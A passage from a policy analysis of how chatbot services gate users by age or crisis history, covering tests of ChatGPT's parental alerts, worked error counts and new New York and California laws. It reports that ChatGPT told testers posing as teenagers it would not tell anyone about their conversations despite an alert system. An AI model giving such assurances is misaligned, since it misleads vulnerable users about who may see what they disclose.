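| Stamatis and colleagues, judge | 600 real conversations | 6 of 6 | 0.8% |
| *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening* | 250 single posts | 90% of posts from the suicide forum | About 23% |

None of this shows how well detection works over months of use. Only 47 of the 400 simulated conversations had 19 or more turns. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues argue that users often deteriorate over days or weeks and hundreds of exchanges, while most safety tests score a chatbot after a few messages. They describe a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT that included more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts.

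OpenAI has tested longer conversations, but it published scores for the chatbot's replies, not error rates for detection. In May 2026 it said its updates had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. It didn't give the starting score, so the score could have risen from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### The test of parental alerts

Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether OpenAI's alerts reach parents. Its testers entered more than 4,000 prompts in ChatGPT, on topics from homework to suicide, before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026. They explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. No parent account received an alert, according to the institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published on 7 October.

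Some of these conversations lasted an hour. In one, a tester posing as a teenager wrote about needing to make a plan to end her life. Fowler reports that the testers received four alerts in total, and only on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects. Two of the alerts came from a set of 450 prompts, even though child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged beforehand that 251 of those prompts warranted a crisis resource. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) adds that neither alert was repeated as the sensitive conversations continued.

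The institute concluded that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI offered another explanation, telling reporters that linking a parent's account to a teenager's can take several hours because it must first confirm the parent's identity. Most of the testing may therefore have finished before the alerts were active, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). OpenAI says it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour once accounts are linked.

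Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for more than three hours. This weakens OpenAI's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since "several hours" could mean more than three. The accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had presumably also been linked for longer, so the test can't fully separate the two explanations. A better test would be to link an account, use it only for ordinary conversations for a week, and then start the first conversation about suicide. If no alert came, the delay in linking couldn't be the reason.

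After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But among the prompts that the clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that recommended a medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports OpenAI's response that its larger-scale data showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 over the same period. These findings could both be true, since the total might rise because more teenagers discuss suicide or because OpenAI identifies more users as teenagers, even if each conversation is less likely to include a hotline.

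The testers were adults pretending to be teenagers, so their results don't show what proportion of real crises go unreported. A new account used straight away to talk about suicide may not resemble most real teenagers' accounts, and a system that uses account history may give it less weight. But some teenagers will open a new account during a crisis. The testers' messages were also explicit, which should have made them easier to detect than messages from real teenagers, who may be much vaguer.

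The test also provides almost no information about false alarms. A system that alerted parents after every mention of sadness would have passed easily but would be useless to families. Judging the threshold would require knowing how many alerts OpenAI sends to real parents and how many are justified.

Alerts also can't protect teenagers whom OpenAI treats as adults and who have no linked parent. OpenAI told Fried that its age prediction can take up to two weeks, during which users get some extra content protections, though weaker ones than in ChatGPT for Teens.

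### What users leave out

Monitoring doesn't require questions at sign-up, but it still depends on what users choose to say, including the reasons they give for a request. Someone who asks about suicide may say that the question is for a novel or an essay, or that they are worried about a friend. This is often true, but the service can't check it, so a system that always accepted the stated reason would be relying on self-report again.

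OpenAI's policy for teenagers ignores their stated purpose. In September 2025, the company said it would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. Under this policy, a teenager gains nothing by lying about their purpose, but one who wants to write a story about a friend's suicide can't get help with it.

Users who know that mentioning suicidal thoughts may trigger an alert can also stop mentioning them. The discomfort of lying, *c* in the earlier model of concealment, is probably smaller under monitoring, because users can leave out a subject without lying but can't falsely answer no to a direct question without doing so. Truthful users now risk losing privacy, or control over who finds out, rather than access.

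The closest evidence comes from Knorr and Ammerman's smartphone study, in which many participants understated or hid suicidal thoughts that, if reported, could have led to a phone call. But they were answering a researcher's questions. People who turn to a chatbot for comfort may be more willing to talk or forget that anyone could be watching.

Neither Areias and colleagues nor Stamatis and colleagues measured whether people confide less once they know about alerts, and OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't report measuring this either. There is reason to expect an effect, but these sources don't show how large it is.

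An evaluation based on transcripts can't detect users who stop mentioning their suicidal thoughts, because it covers only those who still do. If 300 of 1,000 suicidal users stopped mentioning them after a service announced alerts, the classifier's measured sensitivity could stay the same, but those 300 would no longer get an alert, a helpline number or a sympathetic reply.

To test whether alerts make users hide suicidal thoughts from its chatbot, a service could introduce alerts for a randomly chosen half of its users and tell those users it has done so. Later, it could survey both halves anonymously about whether they had held back such thoughts. Counting flagged conversations would not be enough, because a fall could also mean that the alerts had helped people get better.

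Morrin and colleagues, most of whom are clinicians, write that their highest-risk patients are sometimes "the ones who say the least". They add that two users can write similar things in very different states of mind, so a transcript alone can't reliably show a user's mental state.

The chatbot's response can also discourage disclosure. If the chatbot ends the conversation whenever a user mentions suicide, the user learns not to mention it. Morrin and colleagues point to research on psychotherapy, where ending treatment too early is associated with poorer outcomes. They also point to research on crisis lines, where an unplanned disconnection can interrupt a caller's recovery. They don't claim this proves that any particular chatbot rule is harmful.

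Trusted Contact gives users less reason to hide things than parental alerts do, because users choose the contact and get a warning before any message is sent. But the people who most fear an alert are unlikely to sign up. Teenagers can disconnect a linked parent, but the parent is then notified, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Just Changed How ChatGPT Works for Teens*.

Hiding the alerts from users so that they disclose more would mislead them, just as hiding a rule that restricts access does. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media told the website Futurism that ChatGPT assured testers posing as teenagers that it wouldn't tell anyone about their conversations. A real teenager who believed this might feel betrayed by an alert.

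### Scanning, false alarms and the police

To find the few users at risk, a service has to scan the conversations of everyone it monitors. These can include accounts of illness, affairs and abuse that people have never shared with anyone else. Only software scans most users' conversations, but when it flags a serious concern, trained staff review the case, presumably by reading at least part of the conversation. OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact doesn't give the number of conversations staff read or the number of mistaken notifications they send.

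OpenAI concedes that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". Safety summaries can also contain errors. In OpenAI's evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The announcement doesn't mention any way for users to read or correct the summaries. OpenAI deletes them after a limited time, so they should do less damage than a lasting psychiatric label on an account, but a mistaken summary could still affect how ChatGPT responds to someone for a while.

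The most serious consequences come when a company contacts the police. According to *You are never truly anonymous* (Constantin, 2026), Florida deputies arrested a woman at home in October 2026 after Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, reported a conversation in which she had allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office. The arrest report says an automated system flagged the conversation and a person reviewed it before the company reported it to law enforcement. *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private* (Tech Times UK, 2026) says that she had treated Claude like a diary and that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

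That case concerned a threat to other people, and it isn't clear from the news reports whether she meant it. A police visit may save a suicidal person's life or may frighten them badly. The Sona participant who denied any suicidal intent when police arrived shows how hard it can be to tell afterwards whether a visit was necessary. Fear of a visit can also keep people from disclosing anything, as it did for some patients in clinics.

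An alert to the wrong adult could endanger a teenager. OpenAI defends its slow linking process this way, asking what would happen if it connected a teenager to "the wrong parent — or even worse, a bad actor". But confirming that someone is the parent doesn't show that they will respond kindly. A teenager may be suicidal because of violence at home, or because they are gay and fear their parents will find out. An alert could then make the teenager's situation worse, even if the software was right about the risk of suicide.

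Leaving the conversation out of the message protects the teenager's privacy and keeps the parent from reading what the teenager wrote about them. But the parent then learns little about how urgent the danger is, and may demand to see the whole chat. Letting teenagers choose another adult to receive the warning, such as an aunt or a school counsellor, could reduce this risk. Adults can already choose someone with Trusted Contact. For teenagers, the service would have to check that the person was suitable, and some parents would object that they should be the first to know.

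## Choosing a method: error counts, privacy costs and legal duties

Every way of restricting access wrongly admits some people and wrongly blocks others. Comparing these mistakes by the number of people affected is clearer than comparing percentages, because 5% of a service's adults can easily outnumber all the minors who lie about their age.

### Age: one million accounts

Take a chatbot service with 1,000,000 accounts, an adult version and a teen version. The example rests on these assumptions:

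- Minors own 100,000 of the accounts and adults own the other 900,000.
- 30% of the minors claim to be adults. This is an invented figure, somewhat above the 22% of British children whom Ofcom found with an adult age on social media.
- Every adult gives a true age.
- Age inference misses 12% of the minors who lie. This is the error rate reported for OpenAI's system, applied here to liars alone.
- Inference wrongly flags 5% of the adults. This is another invented figure, since OpenAI hasn't published one.
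- Flagged users stay in the teen version until they pass a document or face check, which every adult can pass and no minor can.

Self-declaration puts the 70,000 honest minors in the teen version and lets the other 30,000 into the adult one. Inference then catches 26,400 of those 30,000 and leaves 3,600 in the adult version. It also moves 45,000 adults into the teen version, so only 37% of the 71,400 accounts it flags belong to minors. If the service checked everyone who claimed to be an adult, no minor would get through, but all 900,000 adults would have to show a document or their face.

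| Method | Minors in the adult version | Adults who need a check |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | 30,000 | 0 |
| Self-declaration and inference | 3,600 | 45,000 |
| A check for everyone who claims to be an adult | 0 | 900,000 |

Adding inference to self-declaration requires 45,000 adult checks and catches 26,400 minors, or 1.7 checks for each minor. Moving from inference to universal checks requires another 855,000 adult checks and stops 3,600 more minors, or about 240 checks for each additional minor. Let *M* again be the harm of giving one minor the adult version, and let *C* be the harm of putting one adult through a check. Inference is then worth adding if *M* is more than 1.7 times *C*, and moving to universal checks is worthwhile only if *M* is more than about 240 times *C*.

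The 1.7 figure is too low because it leaves out the privacy everyone loses when software scores their conversations, the time adults misjudged as minors spend in the teen version, and the time minors spend in the adult version before the system catches them, which OpenAI says can be up to two weeks.

*C* depends on the check. A face scan that never leaves the phone burdens an adult very little. Uploading a passport is a greater burden, given the record of leaks, and some adults don't have one. If 11% of the adults had no suitable document, as in the US estimate for driving licences and similar identification, accepting only documents would shut out 99,000 adults under universal checks and about 5,000 under inference.

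### If the minors who lie are harder to detect

If the 12% is an error rate for all minors, and all 12,000 minors the system missed were among the 30,000 who lied, then it missed 40% of those who lied. The rate could be higher, since none of Common Sense Media's test accounts moved to the teen version.

| Share of lying minors missed | Minors left in the adult version | Adults wrongly flagged | Share of flagged accounts that belong to minors |
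|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 3,600 | 45,000 | 37% |
| 40% | 12,000 | 45,000 | 29% |
| 80% | 24,000 | 45,000 | 12% |

Inference inconveniences the same 45,000 adults in every row, but it catches fewer minors as the miss rate rises. At a miss rate of 80%, it requires 7.5 adult checks for each minor it catches. Universal checks compare better as the miss rate rises, because the number of adult checks needed to stop each further minor falls from about 240 to 71 at a miss rate of 40%, and to 36 at 80%. A designer who doesn't know the miss rate among liars therefore can't say whether universal checks are excessive.

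### Crisis history: who the gate restricts

Suppose the same service asks new users about their crisis history and refuses anyone who reports one. Assume that 50,000 of the million have such a history and that half of them deny it, the rate Obegi's review found for denial of suicidal thoughts in interviews. The service would then admit 25,000 people with a crisis history and refuse only the 25,000 who disclosed theirs.

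| Share who deny their history | Restricted | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 38,000 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| 80% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The first row uses the corrected rate at which young patients in the Chicago hospital denied a past suicide attempt, although those patients did not risk losing access to a chatbot by disclosing one. The last row is a guess at what might happen once users learn what the question is for.

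Some people without a crisis history will also misread the question or tick the wrong box. If 1% of these 950,000 people did so, the gate would restrict 9,500 more people. If half of the people with a crisis history denied it, more than a quarter of those restricted would never have had a crisis.

Most people with a crisis history are not in crisis now. Suppose that in a given month 1,000 of the 50,000 people with a history are in crisis, along with 500 people without one (invented figures). If people in crisis are as honest about their history as the others, the gate restricts 500 of the 1,500 people in crisis, plus 24,500 whose crises are in the past. Monitoring that noticed only 40% of current crises would reach 600 people without requiring anyone to report a psychiatric history, provided the response arrived. When Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT's parental alerts, it mostly didn't.

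### Whether restriction helps the people it reaches

A lower denial rate is only good news if the restriction does people good. Of every 1,000 people the gate restricts, let *h* be the number who avoid serious harm because of it, and *l* the number who come to serious harm because they lost something that was helping them. For the 25,000 honest users, the net benefit is

25 × (*h* − *l*)

The gate spares a net 25 people if *h* is 2 and *l* is 1, and harms a net 25 if those values are swapped. The denial rate changes only the multiplier, which rises to 38 when 24% deny their history. So if the restriction does more harm than good, better questions and more honest users make the outcome worse.

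Hudon and Stip's hypothesis about delusions is one reason to think *h* is above zero, and a person who has already had a psychotic episode may be the kind of user it describes. But *l* could easily be larger. Someone turned away at three in the morning, when no friend is awake, loses both the conversation and the helpline number the chatbot might have shown. People who use the chatbot for their job lose that help too. The gate also turns away people who were willing to disclose a crisis, so they may be the ones most ready to accept help.

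Screening studies can't supply either number, because they measure how people answer, not what happens to them after they lose access to a chatbot. A randomised trial could, but it would need roughly 23,500 people in each group, which is nearly everyone with a crisis history in the example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of serious harm from one person per 1,000 to two. A smaller trial could compare sleep, distress or contact with services instead. Until somebody runs a trial, a designer who refuses these users is guessing whether refusal helps or harms them, and by how much.

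The answer probably differs between restrictions. A limit on session length leaves most of the support in place, so its *l* should be much smaller than that of a refusal.

### Giving everyone the protections

A service can avoid sorting its users by giving all of them the protections. Minors then gain nothing by entering a false birth date, and nobody has to disclose a breakdown to be protected. But this restricts more adults. In the age example, all 900,000 adults would get the teen version, compared with 45,000 under inference.

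How much adults lose depends on the protection. They lose almost nothing if a chatbot never encourages self-harm, never claims to be conscious and always shows a crisis number when someone mentions suicide. But a two-hour daily limit would interrupt a programmer who works with a chatbot all day, and switching off the chatbot's memory would make someone with diabetes explain the condition again in every conversation.

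Protections that burden adults little could stay on permanently for everyone. The more burdensome ones could be on by default, with an age check for adults who want them off. A minor would still gain nothing by lying, and children would be protected without the two-week wait for the system to detect them. The number of checks depends on how many adults opt out. If 20% do, 180,000 of the 900,000 adults would be checked, four times as many as under inference. The two methods require the same number of checks if 5% opt out.

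These adults at least chose to be checked, whereas inference flags people on suspicion. But other adults will accept a worse product because they don't want to show their face or don't have a passport, and they won't appear in any count of checks.

The case is stronger for crisis history because there is no good way to check it. Even a session limit that anyone can switch off would initially cover the 25,000 users who denied their history when asked.

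### "Actual knowledge" and the advantage of not knowing

Until recently, US law gave companies some reason to prefer a weak age gate. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the service is directed at children or has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting a child's information. If a ten-year-old types an adult's birth date, a general-purpose service can say it didn't know the user was a child.

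A company can lose that excuse in the middle of a chatbot conversation. Figueira and colleagues explain that, under guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, a company may have actual knowledge when a child announces their age, for instance by naming their school grade in a post. They conclude that telling a chatbot one's age has the same effect, but want the guidance clarified for chatbots. Some state laws also treat wilful disregard of a user's age as knowledge. The FTC has used the actual-knowledge standard against large companies before. It alleged in 2019 that Google knew of children on YouTube, and in 2019 and 2024 that TikTok knew of millions of children on its platform and hadn't removed them.

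COPPA does not protect 13- to 17-year-olds, and it regulates data collection, not what a chatbot may tell a child. It also gives companies a reason not to look for children among their users, since knowing about them brings more legal duties. It is unclear how confident an age prediction must be before it counts as actual knowledge.

### New York

New York's S9051B, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes away most of the advantage of not knowing. The official text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists twelve kinds of "unsafe AI companion features". They include posing as human, claiming a personal relationship with the user, flattery, encouraging secrecy, facilitating self-harm and producing sexually explicit material. A company may provide these features to a user only if two conditions hold:

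1. The user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the company actually knows to be under 18.
2. The company has used a permitted method to determine this.

A company that has never checked anyone's age meets the first condition but not the second. The law firm Fox Rothschild contrasts this with most companion chatbot laws, which protect minors only if the company knows or has reason to believe that a user is a minor.

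The law regulates the method a service uses to determine age, and tolerates some of that method's errors. In the worked example, if all million users lived in New York and the service offered any of these features based on a typed birth date, it would break the law with all 930,000 users who claimed to be adults, including the 900,000 who told the truth. If it used a permitted form of inference, the 3,600 minors it missed would apparently not put it in breach, because it had used a proper method and didn't know their ages.

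The text also sets fallback rules for age checks until the state's detailed regulations take effect. A service may rely on self-declaration only when the user declares that they are a minor. That fits the incentives, since nobody gains access by claiming to be a minor. The service must offer more than one method, and at least one must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the service. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it, and may not use it for anything else.

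The detailed regulations come from an earlier law on social media feeds, the SAFE for Kids Act. The state's attorney general released them on 28 July 2026, and the act takes effect on 25 January 2027, according to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*. S9051B itself takes effect on 1 January, so the fallback rules probably govern at least the first few weeks. (Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) mentions a news report that gives 1 June instead, but the enacted text and Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, both give January.)

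ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026) says the regulations set standards for accuracy, reliability and privacy but don't prescribe a technology. Net Influencer's *New York Sets January 2027 Deadline for Kids Act* reports that a method must have a low false-positive rate and detect at least 98% of attempts to get round it. The 98% presumably refers to tricks such as holding up someone else's photograph, so it can't be compared directly with the 12% miss rate. When the rules were still a draft, KGI (2025), a technology policy institute at Georgetown University, argued for a better balance between accuracy and availability because some methods have high error rates. A strict standard protects more minors but can leave adults with fewer ways to prove their age.

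The law's restriction on one of the twelve features creates a problem for monitoring. It covers the use of information about a user's mental health that the chatbot acquired more than 12 hours ago or in an earlier session. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next, seem to use such information, and the law has no exception for safety. Read literally, it would prevent a chatbot from taking into account on Tuesday that a 15-year-old had talked about suicide on Monday. A court or the attorney general may well interpret the law more sensibly, but a designer can't count on this.

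The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and can ask a court to order the destruction of illegally obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

### California

California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, requires the operator of a companion chatbot either to determine each user's age or to apply the children's protections to all users. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new obligations start on 1 July. The law defines a companion chatbot by what the system can do, so it probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots, according to Eichen and Leong (2026) in *Adam's Law*.

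The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), sets default protections that a service could apply to everyone. By default, the chatbot has no memory across conversations, sends no push notifications, and limits use to one hour per session and two hours per day. Only a parent can change these settings for a child. A service that applies them to everyone may change them for a user only if it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child. An adult who wants a third hour in a day must therefore give the service evidence of age, much as in the two-tier arrangement above.

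For a chatbot that people use through an app, that evidence will mostly be an age signal from the phone. California will require operating systems to send this signal, and Eichen and Leong explain that a developer who receives it counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range.

If a web browser provides no such signal, the operator must fall back on the standard in California's 2024 social media law. According to the California Attorney General, that law lets a service treat a user as an adult if it actually knows, or has reasonably determined, that the user is not a minor. Jones Day's *California Attorney General Publishes Proposed Regulations Implementing Social Media Addiction Law* (2026) reports that, under the proposed regulations, relying on a user's own claim to be an adult is "not reasonable". The accepted methods include government identification, cryptographic techniques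 and biological or behavioural signals, so a service could use face estimation or age inference if it can show that they work.

The law has therefore moved self-reported age checks from the chatbot to the phone. Typing a false birth year into a chatbot's website doesn't prove a 15-year-old's age, but a 15-year-old who entered that year when setting up a phone may be treated as a known adult in every app.

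If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, Adam's Law also requires it to notify a linked parent, give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line, or both. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the alert to parents as compulsory, but the law allows the crisis line instead, unless the operator learns that the child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. An operator shouldn't alert a parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, which partly answers the worry about violent homes. An operator that does alert a parent must also tell the child.

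After an alert, the operator has to keep conversations for at least three years if they show a risk of self-harm. A teenager who regrets confiding in a chatbot can't have them erased before then. The records may matter in court, since the law lets a harmed child or their parent sue, but keeping them gives teenagers who know about the rule another reason to say nothing.

California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for referring anyone who expresses suicidal thoughts to crisis services, whatever their age or past. It therefore addresses suicide risk through monitoring and protections for everyone. Adam's Law does not require users to report a crisis history. Refusing people access because of their psychiatric history might also violate disability discrimination law.

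### Britain, the European Union and Australia

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 also doesn't count a user's statement of age alone as age verification or age estimation, but it applies less clearly to chatbots. As passed, the act mainly covers search engines, pornography and services where users see one another's content, so whether it applies to a private chat depends on what the chatbot can do.

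The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors, issued under the Digital Services Act, also reject self-declaration, but they are addressed to online platforms that spread users' content to the public, which a chatbot doesn't do in a private conversation.

Australia bans under-16s from having social media accounts. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, also cover AI companion chatbots and require age checks to keep sexually explicit and self-harm material from minors.

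### Objections to the new laws

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes both age checks for all users and legal time limits, arguing that such rules inconvenience adults, force chatbots to collect more personal information and cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose wants Congress to require operating systems to offer an opt-in "child flag". A parent would switch it on once per device, and apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for it.

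A parent sets the flag rather than the child, and it doesn't burden adults, who need no age check. Suppose parents set the flag for 60% of the 100,000 minors in the age example, and 30% of the remaining 40,000 claim to be adults. Then 12,000 minors get the adult version, as many as under inference with a 40% miss rate. The real result would probably be worse, because the children of careful parents may be the ones who would have told the truth anyway, and a child can borrow an unflagged device. A flag is therefore a good first layer but works poorly without other safeguards.

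Business groups object to the breadth of New York's definitions. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State complained that an earlier version of the bill covered homework tools, language-learning apps and research assistants. The council argued that the bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

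That overstates the enacted law, which bans certain features but lets minors use a chatbot without them. The narrower complaint is stronger, because the exemption for research and technical assistance applies only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics, and few general-purpose chatbots are built that way. One of the banned features is output framed as the chatbot's personal opinion. A tutoring program that writes "I think your second paragraph is weak" might violate this ban, though the student would lose nothing if it wrote "the second paragraph is weak" instead.

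Not every company opposes this kind of regulation. Lecher reports that OpenAI supported Adam's Law. It may have done so because it already has age prediction and parental controls, which a smaller competitor would have to build.

### The methods side by side

| Attribute | Method | Main error | Data collected | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Self-declaration | Minors who lie get in | Birth date | Minors without protections |
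| Age | Device signal or child flag | Wrong or missing age on the device | Age range | Children whose parents didn't set it |
| Age | Inference | Misses some liars, flags some adults | Topics and habits of every user | Misjudged adults, and everyone's privacy |
| Age | Document or face check | Stops adults without documents and many who look young | Images of a document or face | Adults |
| Crisis history | Self-report gate | Admits people who deny it | Psychiatric history | People who answered honestly |
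| Crisis history | Inference | Confuses the topic of a chat with the user's past | A psychiatric label | People with a wrong or exposed label |
| Present risk | Monitoring | Late or missed crises, false alarms | Conversations | Everyone's privacy, and users whom an alert endangers |
| None needed | Protections for everyone | Limits adults who didn't need them | None, unless an adult opts out | Adults |

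### An order for making the decision

1. Name the feature that causes the harm, such as erotica or five-hour conversations, and estimate what adults would lose without it. If they would lose little, remove it for everyone. That feature then needs no gate.
2. For the remaining features, look up the law wherever the users live. In New York, a typed adult birth date will not be enough to unlock any of the twelve listed features. California's proposed rules reject it for browsers.
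3. If the attribute is crisis history, don't build a gate. Offer everyone optional limits, show crisis contacts and monitor for present risk. If the monitoring includes alerts, test that they arrive before telling anyone to rely on them.
4. If the attribute is age, believe users who say they are minors and protect them at once. Use a device signal or a parent's flag where there is one.
5. Treat a claim to be an adult as one piece of evidence. FPF's *California SB 976 Comment Letter* (2026), from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, likewise gives self-declaration a place in a layered system but not as a standalone method.
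6. Redo the million-account example with the service's own figures. Estimate how many minors lie by asking a random group of users when nothing depends on the answer. Measure how often inference misses those who lie, not minors in general.
7. Work out how many more adults each stricter method would check for every further minor it stopped. If the answer is 240, whoever approves the method should write down why the harm to one minor outweighs 240 checks.
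8. Offer at least one check that doesn't need a government document, receive only "over 18" from it, and have the images deleted immediately. Give a named team the job of correcting mistakes.
9. Before launch, open test accounts and confirm that a correct label changes what the product does. Repeat the test and the measurements every few months.
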